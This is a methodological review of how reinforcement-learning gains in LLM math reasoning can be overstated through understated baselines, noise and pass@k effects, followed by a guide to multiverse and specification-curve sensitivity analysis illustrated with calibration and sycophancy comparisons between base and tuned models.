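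Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), examined these two papers and five others, three of which rewarded a model for its own confidence. They concluded that most of the seven understated the starting model's score, which left the size of the improvement unclear. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored below a properly measured starting model. They suspected that the starting scores were too low because of answer formats that the graders couldn't read, unsuitable temperatures, short output limits and prompts without solved examples.

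### How much of the gains remained

Chandak and colleagues did not rerun any models. They compared each paper's baseline with Qwen's official figures or with those of Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, who had tested many reasoning models in one standard setup. For Wang and colleagues' model and the models in *Spurious Rewards*, the second source gives these results on MATH-500:

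| Model and reward | Reported scores (%) | Re-measured baseline (%) | Reported gain | Remaining gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, one training problem | 36.0 → 73.6 | 51.7 | 37.6 | 21.9 |
| 7B, correct answers | 49.4 → 78.5 | 64.3 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| 7B, majority answers | 49.4 → 76.5 | 64.3 | 27.1 | 12.2 |
| 7B, wrong answers | 49.4 → 73.5 | 64.3 | 24.1 | 9.2 |
| 7B, random | 49.4 → 70.8 | 64.3 | 21.4 | 6.5 |
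| 7B, any answer in a box | 49.4 → 63.2 | 64.3 | 13.8 | −1.1 |

Measured against the re-measured baseline, more than half of the gain from training on one problem remains, but less than a third of the gain from training with random rewards does. Rewarding the model only for putting an answer in the required box leaves it slightly below that baseline.

The same check gives a mixed result for *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025), one of the confidence papers. Its trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 82.3% on MATH-500, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 77.1% for the same model without this training. On AMC, a set of 40 contest problems, the trained model scored 51.8%, and they measured 52.8% without the training.

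These subtractions take a final score from one group and a baseline from another. If Hochlehnert and colleagues' setup scored every model 15 points higher, the trained models would rise too, and the original gains would still hold. Prabhu worked on both papers, so the higher baseline isn't fully independent, but this is a minor concern because the SimpleRL-Zoo and Absolute Zero papers report similar baselines for the 7B model, 63.6% and 64.8%.

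Two results suggest that the first worry is mostly unfounded as well. One is in the appendix of *Spurious Rewards*, where Shao and colleagues gave the untrained 7B model five different prompts:

| Prompt | MATH-500 (%) | Answers the grader could read (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4 | 78.9 |
| "Math Problem:" | 55.8 | 72.1 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo's | 63.2 | 85.4 |
| Hochlehnert and colleagues' | 61.6 | 93.1 |
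| Latin placeholder text | 68.8 | 84.1 |

They then trained the model under each prompt. With the default, "Math Problem:" and SimpleRL-Zoo prompts, it ended at about the same accuracy, despite starting points 14 points apart. A better prompt therefore raised the baseline much more than the final score. (The best prompt was meaningless filler, and accuracy doesn't follow readability closely, so formatting can't be the whole problem.)

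Hochlehnert and colleagues also tested some models before and after reinforcement learning. Three models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 12.2 to 15.1 points on MATH-500, and one trained from the 1.5B version gained 21.8. These gains are close to the remaining gains of 14.2 and 21.9 in the table, so reinforcement learning with correct answers seems to improve these base models, but by about half as much as the original papers reported.

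### What a random reward can teach

Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the gains that remain need another explanation. Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code when solving problems, though it can't run the code. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when they included code and 28.0% when they didn't. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%. Prompting the model to use code, without this training, raised its accuracy by 15.0 points.

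More frequent code can explain only part of the gain. If accuracy with and without code had stayed fixed, even a model that always used code would have reached only 60.9%, not 70.8%. The answers with code must also have become more accurate, perhaps because they contained less repetition. A reward for avoiding repetition also improved the Qwen2.5-Math models.

The paper's February 2026 revision traces the effect to clipping, a part of the GRPO training method that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. The limit is proportional to the token's current probability, so with a limit of 20%, a token at 0.90 can rise to 1, while a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Updates driven by noise can therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. When the researchers turned clipping off, random rewards gave no meaningful improvement on average.

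The same rewards rarely helped Llama or OLMo 2 models. *Reasoning or Memorization?* proposes that Qwen2.5 had already seen the benchmark problems in pretraining, and reports that on freshly generated arithmetic, only accurate rewards improved a model over its base. Shao and colleagues' own results are consistent with this. Random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American high-school contest, but the gains from all the weak rewards mostly vanished on the 2025 edition, which came out after the models. The 2025 problems are also harder for these models, so memorization isn't the only possible explanation. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute such conflicting results to differences in how well models already suit the task.

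The single problem that took Wang and colleagues' model to 73.6% can hardly have taught it much math either, because the model could usually solve that problem before any training. The same is largely true of another problem that worked well as the only training example. It asks for a wind speed, and before training the model gave the right value, 12.7, in 57.8% of attempts. The reward used a slightly wrong answer, 12.8. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that for some training problems the gain may come mainly from fixing the format of answers, and that format fixes also account for a large part of the gain from the full dataset.

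### The size of the noise

Even a good prompt leaves a lot of noise in these benchmarks. AIME has 30 questions a year, so one more right answer adds 3.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters and changed one setting at a time:

| What changed | Largest effect on accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Random seed | 15 on AIME 2024, 13 on AMC |
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | 15 |
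| Top-p, from 0 to 1 | 8 |
| Hardware, across five computing clusters | 8 on AIME 2024 |
| Evaluation software | 4.5 on AIME 2024 |

The seed sets the random choices made in sampling, so the first row shows how far the results of otherwise identical tests can differ. These are the largest effects, and typical ones are smaller. The software comparison covered only two models, and one model's score didn't change. Leaving out the chat template also lowered accuracy, especially for instruction-tuned models, and a short output limit cut off answers.

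Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on small benchmarks. For R1-Distill 1.5B, the standard deviation between runs on AIME 2024 was 4.8 points, so the average of ten runs has a standard error of about 1.5 points. But AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, and if they happen to favor one model, that model will look better however many times researchers repeat the test.

They also recommend choosing the best temperature and top-p for each model. As with prompts, this choice should be based on different questions from those used in the comparison, because when many settings are tried on a 30-question test, the highest score will be partly due to luck.

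### Which gains survived

With these precautions, the benefit of reinforcement learning depended largely on the starting model. The table shows five of the models that Hochlehnert and colleagues retested:

| Before → after reinforcement learning (%) | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B → Open-RS1 | 84.9 → 85.1 | 28.7 → 28.9 | 22.3 → 21.3 |
| R1-Distill 1.5B → FastCuRL | 84.9 → 87.9 | 28.7 → 36.3 | 22.3 → 27.0 |
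| R1-Distill 1.5B → DeepScaleR | 84.9 → 87.8 | 28.7 → 37.0 | 22.3 → 30.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B → Oat-Zero | 64.3 → 79.4 | 20.7 → 28.0 | 8.7 → 8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Open Reasoner Zero | 64.6 → 83.9 | 3.3 → 19.7 | 0.0 → 15.7 |

DeepSeek made R1-Distill by SFT on R1's reasoning, so it is already a tuned model. Most attempts to improve it further made no significant difference. The developers of the Open-RS models reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, but none held up when re-measured.

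Hochlehnert and colleagues call DeepScaleR the only robust improvement on R1-Distill. That seems too strict on FastCuRL, which averages 52.9% across the study's six benchmarks, compared with 53.0% for DeepScaleR and 48.4% for R1-Distill. FastCuRL and DeepScaleR differ mainly on AIME 2025, where the gap is about one question.

Training from base models produced consistent and significant gains, but most of the tuned models did no better than Qwen's own Instruct versions. Open Reasoner Zero was the main exception. The paper also reports that SFT on written reasoning gave larger and more general gains than reinforcement learning. However, the SFT data came from larger models, while reinforcement learning used only the model's own attempts, so the difference in gains can't be attributed to the method alone.

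One baseline in the standard setup also looks too low. Qwen2.5-1.5B scores 3.3% on MATH-500, while its Instruct version scores 57.5%. The base model probably failed to give answers that could be parsed. If so, even this careful study contains the error it warns about.

### At least one success in *k* attempts

If reinforcement learning raises accuracy over a correctly measured baseline, the model may have learned to solve new problems, or it may more reliably solve problems it could already solve sometimes. Researchers try to distinguish these possibilities with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right (pass@1 is ordinary accuracy).

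The usual estimator comes from the 2021 paper on OpenAI's Codex. Draw *n* attempts at each of *P* problems, with *n* at least as large as *k*, and let *c*ᵢ be the number of right answers to problem *i*. Then

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\left[1 - \binom{n-c_i}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

The ratio is the share of possible sets of *k* attempts that contain no right answer. If 2 of 10 attempts are right and *k* = 5, then 56 of the 252 possible sets contain no right answer, so the estimator gives a pass@5 of 1 − 56/252 ≈ 0.78. Using the observed success rate directly gives 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67. Researchers prefer the estimator because this shortcut is too low on average.

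The ranking of two models can reverse as *k* grows. Suppose a benchmark has two problems. A base model solves each 10% of the time, while the model trained with reinforcement learning solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other. At *k* = 1, the trained model leads by 45% to 10%. From *k* = 7, the base model is ahead, and at *k* = 50 it leads by 99% to 50%.

### Do base models catch up?

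Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, found this pattern in real models. Models trained with RLVR scored higher than their base models when both had few attempts (small *k*), but lower when both had many. Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR mainly helps a model find reasoning paths that the base model already has.

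One objection is that a right answer can be a lucky guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a pass@1 of 0.1% but a pass@256 of 23%. Base models give more varied answers, so they benefit more from luck. A stricter score, CoT-pass@k, counts an attempt only if its reasoning is also correct. Its proponents report that, by this measure, RLVR does extend what models can solve in math. The score is better in principle, but it requires a reliable judge of reasoning.

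Other replies question whether the finding applies to all reinforcement learning. *ProRL* (2025) argues that longer training expands what a model can solve, and *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) argues that models can learn new skills by combining old ones. Both could be right about their own training runs without contradicting Yue and colleagues' measurements.

Hochlehnert and colleagues looked for a related effect, in which training raises pass@1 but lowers pass@k, and report no consistent sign of it. Their figures are less reassuring when averaged over the three contests they used:

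| Average gain over the starting model (points) | Pass@1 | Pass@5 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models trained with reinforcement learning | 3.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| One model trained with SFT | 7.8 | 10.3 | 11.2 |

The models trained with reinforcement learning don't do worse than the models they started from, but their advantage is gone by the fifth attempt, much as Yue and colleagues would predict. The SFT model's advantage grows with more attempts, which is consistent with it having learned something new from its larger teacher. Ten attempts are too few to test what happens at large *k*.

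### Borrowing a few of the trained model's tokens

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, published the most detailed test so far in October 2026. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and no SFT, then tested both models on 120 AIME problems. They also built a hybrid, which compares the two models' most likely next tokens at every step. Where these agree, the hybrid samples from the base model. Where they differ, it takes the trained model's token. They repeated the pass@k test with Qwen3-8B:

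| Pass@k (%) | 1 | 16 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, base | 10.3 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 52.5 | 61.6 |
| 4B, trained | 19.8 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 57.1 | 61.4 |
| 4B, hybrid | 19.0 | 41.7 | 54.7 | 61.0 | 67.5 |
| 8B, base | 19.8 | 38.6 | 50.2 | 58.1 | 68.3 |
| 8B, trained | 28.3 | 50.1 | 57.4 | 60.6 | 66.8 |
| 8B, hybrid | 27.2 | 51.7 | 58.3 | 64.2 | 72.5 |

The base models catch up with the tuned models at 256 attempts but don't clearly overtake them. The 4B models are level, and the 1.5-point gap between the 8B models is small for 120 problems. Zhang and colleagues graded only the final answers, so lucky guesses may have helped the base models.

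In the main run, the hybrid took about 4% of its tokens from the trained model and the rest from the base model, and it recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1. The borrowed tokens can also affect the other 96% of the text, because the base model continues from each of them. The hybrid's responses averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly twice the base model's 3,248.

At 256 attempts, the 4B hybrid beats the trained model by 6.1 points, with a 95% interval of 0.8 to 11.0. It beats the base model by 5.9 points, but that interval just includes zero. Choosing one of the two models at random for each whole response, at matched pass@1, reached only 61.45%. The trained model's choices are therefore useful beyond the problems it can solve by itself, and much of its gain doesn't require the loss of diversity that came with it. Zhang and colleagues add that this doesn't show that reinforcement learning creates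 new reasoning paths. The hybrid runs both models at every step, so equal numbers of attempts don't mean equal compute.

Part of the gain again seems to come from an understated baseline. The trained model nearly always began with "Alright", while the base model sometimes just continued the chat template. Forcing the base model to start with "Alright" raised its pass@1 from 10.0% to 13.2%, which is 35% of the gain from training. That share is uncertain, because starting with "Alright, I" raised pass@1 only to 11.6%. Using the trained model's later tokens after the same opening added another 5.2 points, so most of the gain isn't due to the opening.

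Sampling temperature might also explain why the trained model loses its lead. Zhang and colleagues sampled that model at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and pass@256 was highest at 0.6, so a slightly unsuitable temperature is unlikely to be the cause. But they didn't test temperatures of 1 or higher, and they kept the base model at 0.6, although a higher temperature might have increased its coverage too.

They also tried to reproduce the gain by sharpening the base model's distribution over whole responses, using Karan and Du's method. On MATH-500, this recovered 18% of the 4B model's gain. On AIME, it was no better than greedy decoding and nearly doubled the share of responses without a final answer. These results are evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model's distribution, but they are not decisive, because there are doubts about whether such methods sample from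 the sharpened distribution.

### Do base models beat tuned ones at math?

*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe et al., January 2026) reported that base models often beat tuned ones, even at math. It used pass@20 to compare models from five families, with up to a trillion parameters. On GSM8K with no examples in the prompt, the base version of Llama 3 70B scored 32.7 points higher than the tuned version, and the base version of Kimi K2 scored 31.2 points higher than its tuned version.

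Munjal and colleagues used different decoding methods for base and tuned models. For base models, they used CoT decoding, which starts from each of the most likely first tokens and continues greedily, so every attempt begins differently. For tuned models, they used ordinary repeated sampling, which can produce the same opening repeatedly. Varied attempts tend to raise pass@20, so this difference favors the base models.

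It can't explain the result on GSM8K, however. Kimi K2's base model scored 98.9%, which puts the tuned version at about 68%. Even twenty identical attempts would give a pass@20 equal to pass@1, and a model of this size should solve far more than 68% of grade-school problems on the first attempt. With eight solved examples in the prompt, the tuned model scored 95.8% and the base model 97.9%, so nearly all of the gap disappeared even though the decoding methods still differed.

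A more likely cause is that the grader couldn't parse many of the tuned models' answers until the examples demonstrated the expected format. Munjal and colleagues found a similar problem on MATH-500. The base version of Qwen3-14B led its tuned version by 10.8 points with the standard grader, but by 0.8 points with Math-Verify, a program that recognizes equivalent answers. They don't report results from a second grader on GSM8K, so this explanation is untested there.

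Decoding probably matters more on MedCalc, a set of clinical calculations on which six of the eight base models scored higher than their tuned versions. Their lead was most consistent on questions about risk, severity and diagnosis, many of which ask for a score that is a small whole number. If a score has ten equally likely values, 20 random guesses will include the right one 88% of the time. On diagnosis, the base version of Qwen3-0.6B scored 93.3%, while the tuned Kimi K2, a model more than a thousand times larger, scored 68.3%. Varied guessing explains that result much better than medical reasoning does.

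The largest MedCalc gap, 33.1 points for Llama 3 3B, may also come from an error in the table. The scores listed for its base model are identical to those of SmolLM 3B's base model in six of seven categories. Munjal and colleagues leave the obvious next test, using the same decoding for both groups, to future work.

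## How to run and report a sensitivity analysis

A sensitivity analysis repeats a comparison under many defensible specifications to see how much the result depends on which one is chosen. Psychologists and other behavioral scientists developed two versions about ten years ago, when many published findings had failed to replicate. Both need only small changes to compare base and tuned models.

### Multiverse analysis and specification curves

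*Increasing Transparency* (Steegen et al., 2016) introduced multiverse analysis by reanalyzing a published study. That study had reported that, on the fertile days of their cycle, single women were less religious and women in relationships were more religious (p = 0.012). To get this result from the questionnaires, the researchers had to decide which days counted as fertile, how to estimate the next period, who counted as single and whom to exclude. Steegen et al. listed alternatives, mostly ones the same researchers had used in other papers, and formed all 180 combinations, then dropped 60 as inconsistent. The effect was statistically significant in 7 of the remaining 120.

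The method also shows which choices affect the result. In a second study, 88 of 210 combinations gave a significant effect, and the result depended heavily on how to classify women who were "dating or involved with only one partner". Steegen et al. recommend fixing the cause of such ambiguity, which they call deflating the multiverse. Here that means rewriting an ambiguous question.

In *Specification Curve*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) added criteria for choosing specifications, a plot and a statistical test. They reanalyzed a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, using 1,728 specifications. The estimate had the predicted sign in 1,704 of them but was significant in only 37. They then shuffled the names among the hurricanes 500 times to remove any real link between names and deaths. At least 37 specifications were significant in 425 of the shuffled datasets,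 so the evidence for the original claim was no stronger than chance would produce.

Two recent studies applied these methods to language models. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) tested models for anchoring, the pull of an earlier number on a later estimate, under 2,430 specifications. The results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction. *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice* (Crainic, Yee and Koh) used models to simulate respondents to three questions from a 2024 US election survey, under 600 specifications from a grid of 2,592. The gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans kept its direction in 95% of specifications for two of the questions and 83% for the third. On gun control, the framing of the question explained 16% of the variance in responses and the choice of model 6.5%, while on the other two questions the model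 mattered most. The same procedure applies to comparisons of base and tuned models, although both studies examined how models behave rather than what tuning changed.

### From a claim to a grid

The analysis starts with a claim precise enough to rule some specifications out. One such claim is that, on four-option knowledge questions, post-training raises a model's expected calibration error (ECE) above that of the checkpoint it was made from. "Tuning harms calibration" is too vague. This is also a good time to decide how small a difference would be too small to matter.

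The next step is to list the choices and the defensible options for each. In a comparison of base and tuned models, the main choices are the models, the prompt and template, the decoding, the filter for unusable output and the measure. If another model grades the responses, that judge is also a choice. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) systematically varies the judge of the chatbot benchmark Arena-Hard.

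Simonsohn and colleagues keep a specification only if it fits the theory, is statistically valid and isn't redundant. All three criteria apply to comparisons of base and tuned models. Greedy decoding doesn't fit a claim about diversity across repeated samples, because it removes that diversity from both models. ECE with eleven bins is redundant if the grid already includes ECE with ten.

Yang and colleagues provide an example of an invalid specification. They asked models to judge Reddit posts by writing only one of two labels, and counted how often a model sided with a poster the community had judged to be in the wrong. SmolLM3's base model did so on 0.2% of the posts and Olmo 3's on 99.7%, because each gave nearly the same label whatever the post said. From base to final model, the rate rose 65.4 points for SmolLM3 and fell 9.5 points for Olmo 3, but these changes mostly reflect which label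 each base model preferred. Yang and colleagues point out the problem and leave this test out of their summary scores.

Researchers should exclude a specification only for reasons of measurement quality, as here, and they should settle those reasons before they look at the differences. Otherwise they can too easily find fault with the specifications that give an unwelcome answer.

Researchers run the whole grid on the same questions, then sort the differences from smallest to largest and plot them with their confidence intervals. A column of marks below each point shows which options produced it. If the marks for one option cluster at one end of the plot, the size of the difference depends on that choice.

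A number for this is the share of the variance that each choice explains. With Δ̄ as the mean difference over the whole grid, and Δ̄ₒ as the mean over the *n*ₒ specifications that use option *o*,

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_o n_o\,(\bar\Delta_o-\bar\Delta)^2}{\sum_s(\Delta_s-\bar\Delta)^2}$$

### Calibration: 48 differences in one direction

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues published enough scores to build such a grid. They tested six pairs of models with four measures of confidence, and ran each tuned model with and without its chat template. Subtracting the base model's ECE from each tuned score gives 48 differences, shown here in percentage points. The first number in each cell is for plain text and the second for the template:

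| Rise in ECE after tuning | Answer letters | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 / 10.0 | 8.9 / 4.2 | 30.1 / 16.5 | 6.1 / 12.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.2 / 5.2 | 4.8 / 8.6 | 4.0 / 24.0 | 4.1 / 17.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 19.7 / 19.9 | 6.3 / 5.1 | 13.1 / 20.0 | 9.0 / 13.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 7.4 / 9.8 | 10.1 / 6.1 | 18.0 / 27.2 | 9.8 / 20.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.2 / 36.0 | 55.7 / 63.4 | 25.7 / 25.7 | 19.7 / 20.3 |
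| Gemma 3 27B | 12.0 / 14.3 | 19.7 / 27.5 | 2.5 / 15.6 | 19.0 / 12.0 |

All 48 differences are positive, so the direction is stable, but their size varies from 2.2 to 63.4 points, with a median of 13.2. Eight of the ten smallest differences come from the two Llama models, and the four largest come from Gemma 3 4B. Without Gemma 3 4B, the largest difference is still more than ten times the smallest.

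The choice of model explains 48% of the variance, the measure 3% and the template 2%. The measure still matters, because its effect depends on the model, and this interaction explains another 39%. Removing the template raises Gemma 3 27B's error by 2.5 points when the model states a percentage and by 19.7 points with P(True). For Llama 3.1 8B, the rise is much larger with the stated percentage. Averaging across models mostly cancels these opposite differences between the measures.

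The stable direction also depends on which prompts the grid includes. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran another prompt, which puts the answer to be judged in the user's message instead of the assistant's. It adds 18 differences, nine of them negative. Whether they belong in the grid depends on the claim. This prompt doesn't test whether tuned models are overconfident in their own answers. But including it seems defensible if the claim is that tuning makes models worse at judging whether an answer is right, and the tally then becomes 57 of 66.

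### Sycophancy: nine differences that split by benchmark

Yang and colleagues' scores, from three benchmarks and three model families, give a smaller grid. These are the changes from base to final model, in percentage points:

| | SmolLM3 | Olmo 3 | Tülu 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval (rebuttals) | −23.3 | −10.5 | −13.3 | −15.7 |
| Opinion questions | +20.3 | +21.9 | +21.4 | +21.2 |
| ELEPHANT (advice) | +33.3 | +33.9 | +26.5 | +31.2 |
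| Mean | +10.1 | +15.1 | +11.5 | +12.2 |

Six differences are positive and three negative, and the benchmark alone determines which. It explains 97% of the variance, and the model family 1%.

Such a clean split is unusual. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents fitted 4,392 specifications to survey data on immigration and support for welfare, and no single choice fully separated the positive results from the negative ones. When one choice does separate them, the most likely reason is that its options measure different things. In that case, the three benchmarks belong on separate curves, each with its own claim.

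The overall mean of +12.2 suggests that tuning makes models moderately more sycophantic, which isn't true of any benchmark in the table. The means for the three families are also misleading, because each averages two large rises and a fall.

Averages within a benchmark can hide reversals too. Listing SycEval's math and medical questions separately turns the nine differences into twelve, eight positive and four negative, because SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 got worse on medicine. Olmo 3's responses to the Reddit posts show the same problem. From base to final model, the share that validated the poster's feelings rose from 5.1% to 82.4%, while the share that accepted the poster's framing fell from 89.8% to 74.3%. A study should therefore check that the parts of a score move in the same direction before averaging them.

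### Why 48 results are not 48 confirmations

The 48 calibration differences are far from independent. All of them use questions from one benchmark, MMLU, and each base score appears in two differences. If a base model happens to do well on these questions, both differences go up. The chance that all 48 would be positive is therefore not the roughly 1 in 280 trillion it would be if each were an independent coin toss.

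Simonsohn and colleagues show that agreement in sign across all specifications can be weak evidence of an effect. They reanalyzed an experiment in which employers received made-up résumés with distinctively Black or other names. Résumés with Black names got fewer calls in all 90 specifications. But when the researchers shuffled the names, all 90 specifications still agreed in sign in about a quarter of the shuffled datasets. They count such ties as half, which gives p = 0.125 for the agreement in sign. The finding still held up well, because the median effect was larger than in almost any shuffled dataset (p < 0.002).

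For language models, the usual way to allow for shared questions is the bootstrap:

1. Draw as many questions as the test contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep everything that belongs to a question together: both models, all prompts and all four answer options.
3. Recompute every difference in the grid, and a summary such as the median.
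4. Repeat this at least 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the medians is the confidence interval.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used a paired bootstrap of this kind, with 1,000 repetitions, to compare answers in the assistant's message with answers in the user's message. If several questions share a passage or a template, the bootstrap should resample them together as a group.

The bootstrap shows whether the result would hold for these models on similar questions, but not whether it would hold for other models. The model family is the better unit of analysis for that second question, because a developer usually trains its small and large models in much the same way. The average rise in ECE across each family's 16 differences is 10.2 points for Llama, 13.5 for Qwen and 25.1 for Gemma. The mean of the three is 16.3, with an ordinary 95% interval from about −3 to 36. With only three families,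 we can't rule out that a fourth would show no effect, however many specifications we test. The interval is rough with so few observations, and the standard is strict, but a claim about post-training in general has to meet it.

Even model families may not be independent of one another. SmolLM3's preference data came from Tülu 3's, and Olmo 3's midtraining included Tülu 3's SFT data. The three families in Yang and colleagues' study had similar rises on the opinion questions, from 20.3 to 21.9 points, and shared data may be part of the reason.

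### Testing an interaction

Two choices interact when the effect of one depends on the other. The most important case here is whether the chat template affects a tuned model differently from its base. Testing this takes four scores, for both sets of weights in both formats:

$$I = [m(\text{tuned, template}) - m(\text{tuned, plain})] - [m(\text{base, template}) - m(\text{base, plain})]$$

For Llama 3.1 8B, with confidence taken from the answer letters, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured three of the four:

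| ECE (percentage points) | Plain text | Template |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.6 | not measured |
| Tuned | 11.8 | 16.7 |

The template adds 4.9 points to the tuned model's error, but how to interpret that depends on the missing score, the base model's error with the template. If that score were 11.5, the template would add 4.9 points to both models and *I* would be zero, so the template would simply be a harder format. If the base model stayed at 6.6, *I* would be 4.9, and the template would do harm only after training on it. If the base model rose to 20, *I* would be −8.5 and the tuned model would be better calibrated than the base model with the template, which reverses the usual claim.

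To test the interaction, researchers can compute *I* in every bootstrap draw and check whether its 95% interval contains zero. Testing the template's effect in each model separately isn't enough, because the effect may be significant in the tuned model and not in the base model even though the two effects barely differ. With several families, *I* should also have the same sign in most of them.

Whether an interaction appears can also depend on the scale. If a template raises one model's agreement with users from 50% to 67% and another's from 92% to 96%, the increases are 17 and 4 percentage points, but the odds of agreeing roughly double for both models. Both scales are valid, so a study has to specify which one its claim uses.

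The missing score is often hard to get because some base models write gibberish in a chat template. If a base model fails a check like the 80% threshold in Shapira and colleagues' study of games, its score is unreliable, and it's better to leave the interaction untested and say so.

### What to report

Readers can only judge a comparison, or repeat it, if they know its specification. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) found wide variation and inconsistent reporting in choices of model, decoding and answer extraction. A minimum list for base and tuned models would be:

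| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Exact checkpoints | Full repository name and version of both models, and any compression of the weights |
| Descent | Which checkpoint the tuned model was trained from, every stage in between, and the evidence for it |
| Prompts | The full text for each model, including template, system prompt and solved examples |
| Decoding | Temperature, top-p, length limit, number of samples and seeds, for each model |
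| Filtering | The rule for discarding or cutting responses, and the share kept for each model |
| Measure | The formula, what counts as confidence, agreement or distance, and the judge's version and prompt |

Yang and colleagues come close to this standard. They name every checkpoint, including the branches that hold SmolLM3's intermediate stages, and they print their prompts and the phrases at which they cut off a response. They also report ELEPHANT scores with and without the coherence filter, which removed more than half of the base models' responses.

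The list should include software when scores are close. *MisleadQA* (2026), a test of how models handle misleading context, gives the version of each program and notes that one of its six models ran with its weights compressed to 4 bits. Vaccaro also wants researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried before choosing the published ones. This seems the most useful addition, because readers can't work it out from the paper.

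### The objection of cost

A full grid grows quickly, and five choices with four options each already give 1,024 specifications. For most measurements of existing models, though, the added work is modest. The 48 calibration differences come from 72 scores and required no training, and a diversity study can apply several measures to the same saved responses. According to Vaccaro, running another configuration takes seconds and costs pennies. Analysis is also getting cheaper. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) had AI systems analyze the same data independently and reproduced, at low cost, the disagreements found among teams of human analysts.

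Low cost also makes it easier to try many specifications and publish the best-looking one, so a single specification becomes weaker evidence as these experiments get cheaper. Vaccaro warns of an "illusion of robustness", in which researchers report agreement across three model families after choosing those three from a larger set of results.

Some grids still take a lot of compute or labor, especially those that vary the training or need human raters. Simonsohn and colleagues suggest running a random subset when the full set is too large. Varying one choice at a time from a default is common and takes even fewer runs, but it can't detect interactions and would have missed much of the variation in the calibration grid. When resources are limited, it makes sense to vary the choices that have reversed results before, such as the benchmark, the form of the user's objection and whether a diversity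 score counts wrong answers.

### The objection that the grid is arbitrary

A more serious objection is that the researcher still chooses the grid, and can add ten near-copies of a favorable specification or leave out an unfavorable one. In the calibration example, adding one prompt changed the share of supporting specifications from 48 of 48 to 57 of 66. *Validating LLMs in social science* makes a similar point, that testing several prompt wordings covers only the few the researcher thought of. The share of specifications that support a claim is therefore not the probability that the claim is true.

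Steegen et al. and Simonsohn et al. both concede that the choice of specifications is subjective. Steegen et al. reply that showing one arbitrary specification is much more misleading than showing many. Simonsohn et al. add that selective reporting is harder to hide when a researcher has to leave out a whole family of specifications, not just one. They also think a published grid makes disagreements easier to settle, because researchers who accept different specifications can each look up the results for their own set and see whether that is why they disagree.

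These replies are convincing arguments against reporting only one result, but they don't justify any particular grid. *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses* (2025) proposes asking other researchers which options are reasonable. Researchers can also register the grid before running it, then repeat the analysis on a model released afterward, which can't have influenced their choices. Steegen et al. point out that registration alone isn't enough, because a registered specification can be just as arbitrary as any other.

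In a statistics blog post, *What a multiverse good for anyway?*, Jessica (2026) asks how much readers would learn if an AI agent produced a multiverse for every paper. For comparisons of base and tuned models, the answer depends on whether someone investigates the choice that explains the spread in results. The sycophancy grid is informative because its benchmarks differ in identifiable ways, so a researcher can test those differences one at a time. If a grid shows only that results vary, the claim is still open, and the next step is to improve the measurement rather than add more specifications.
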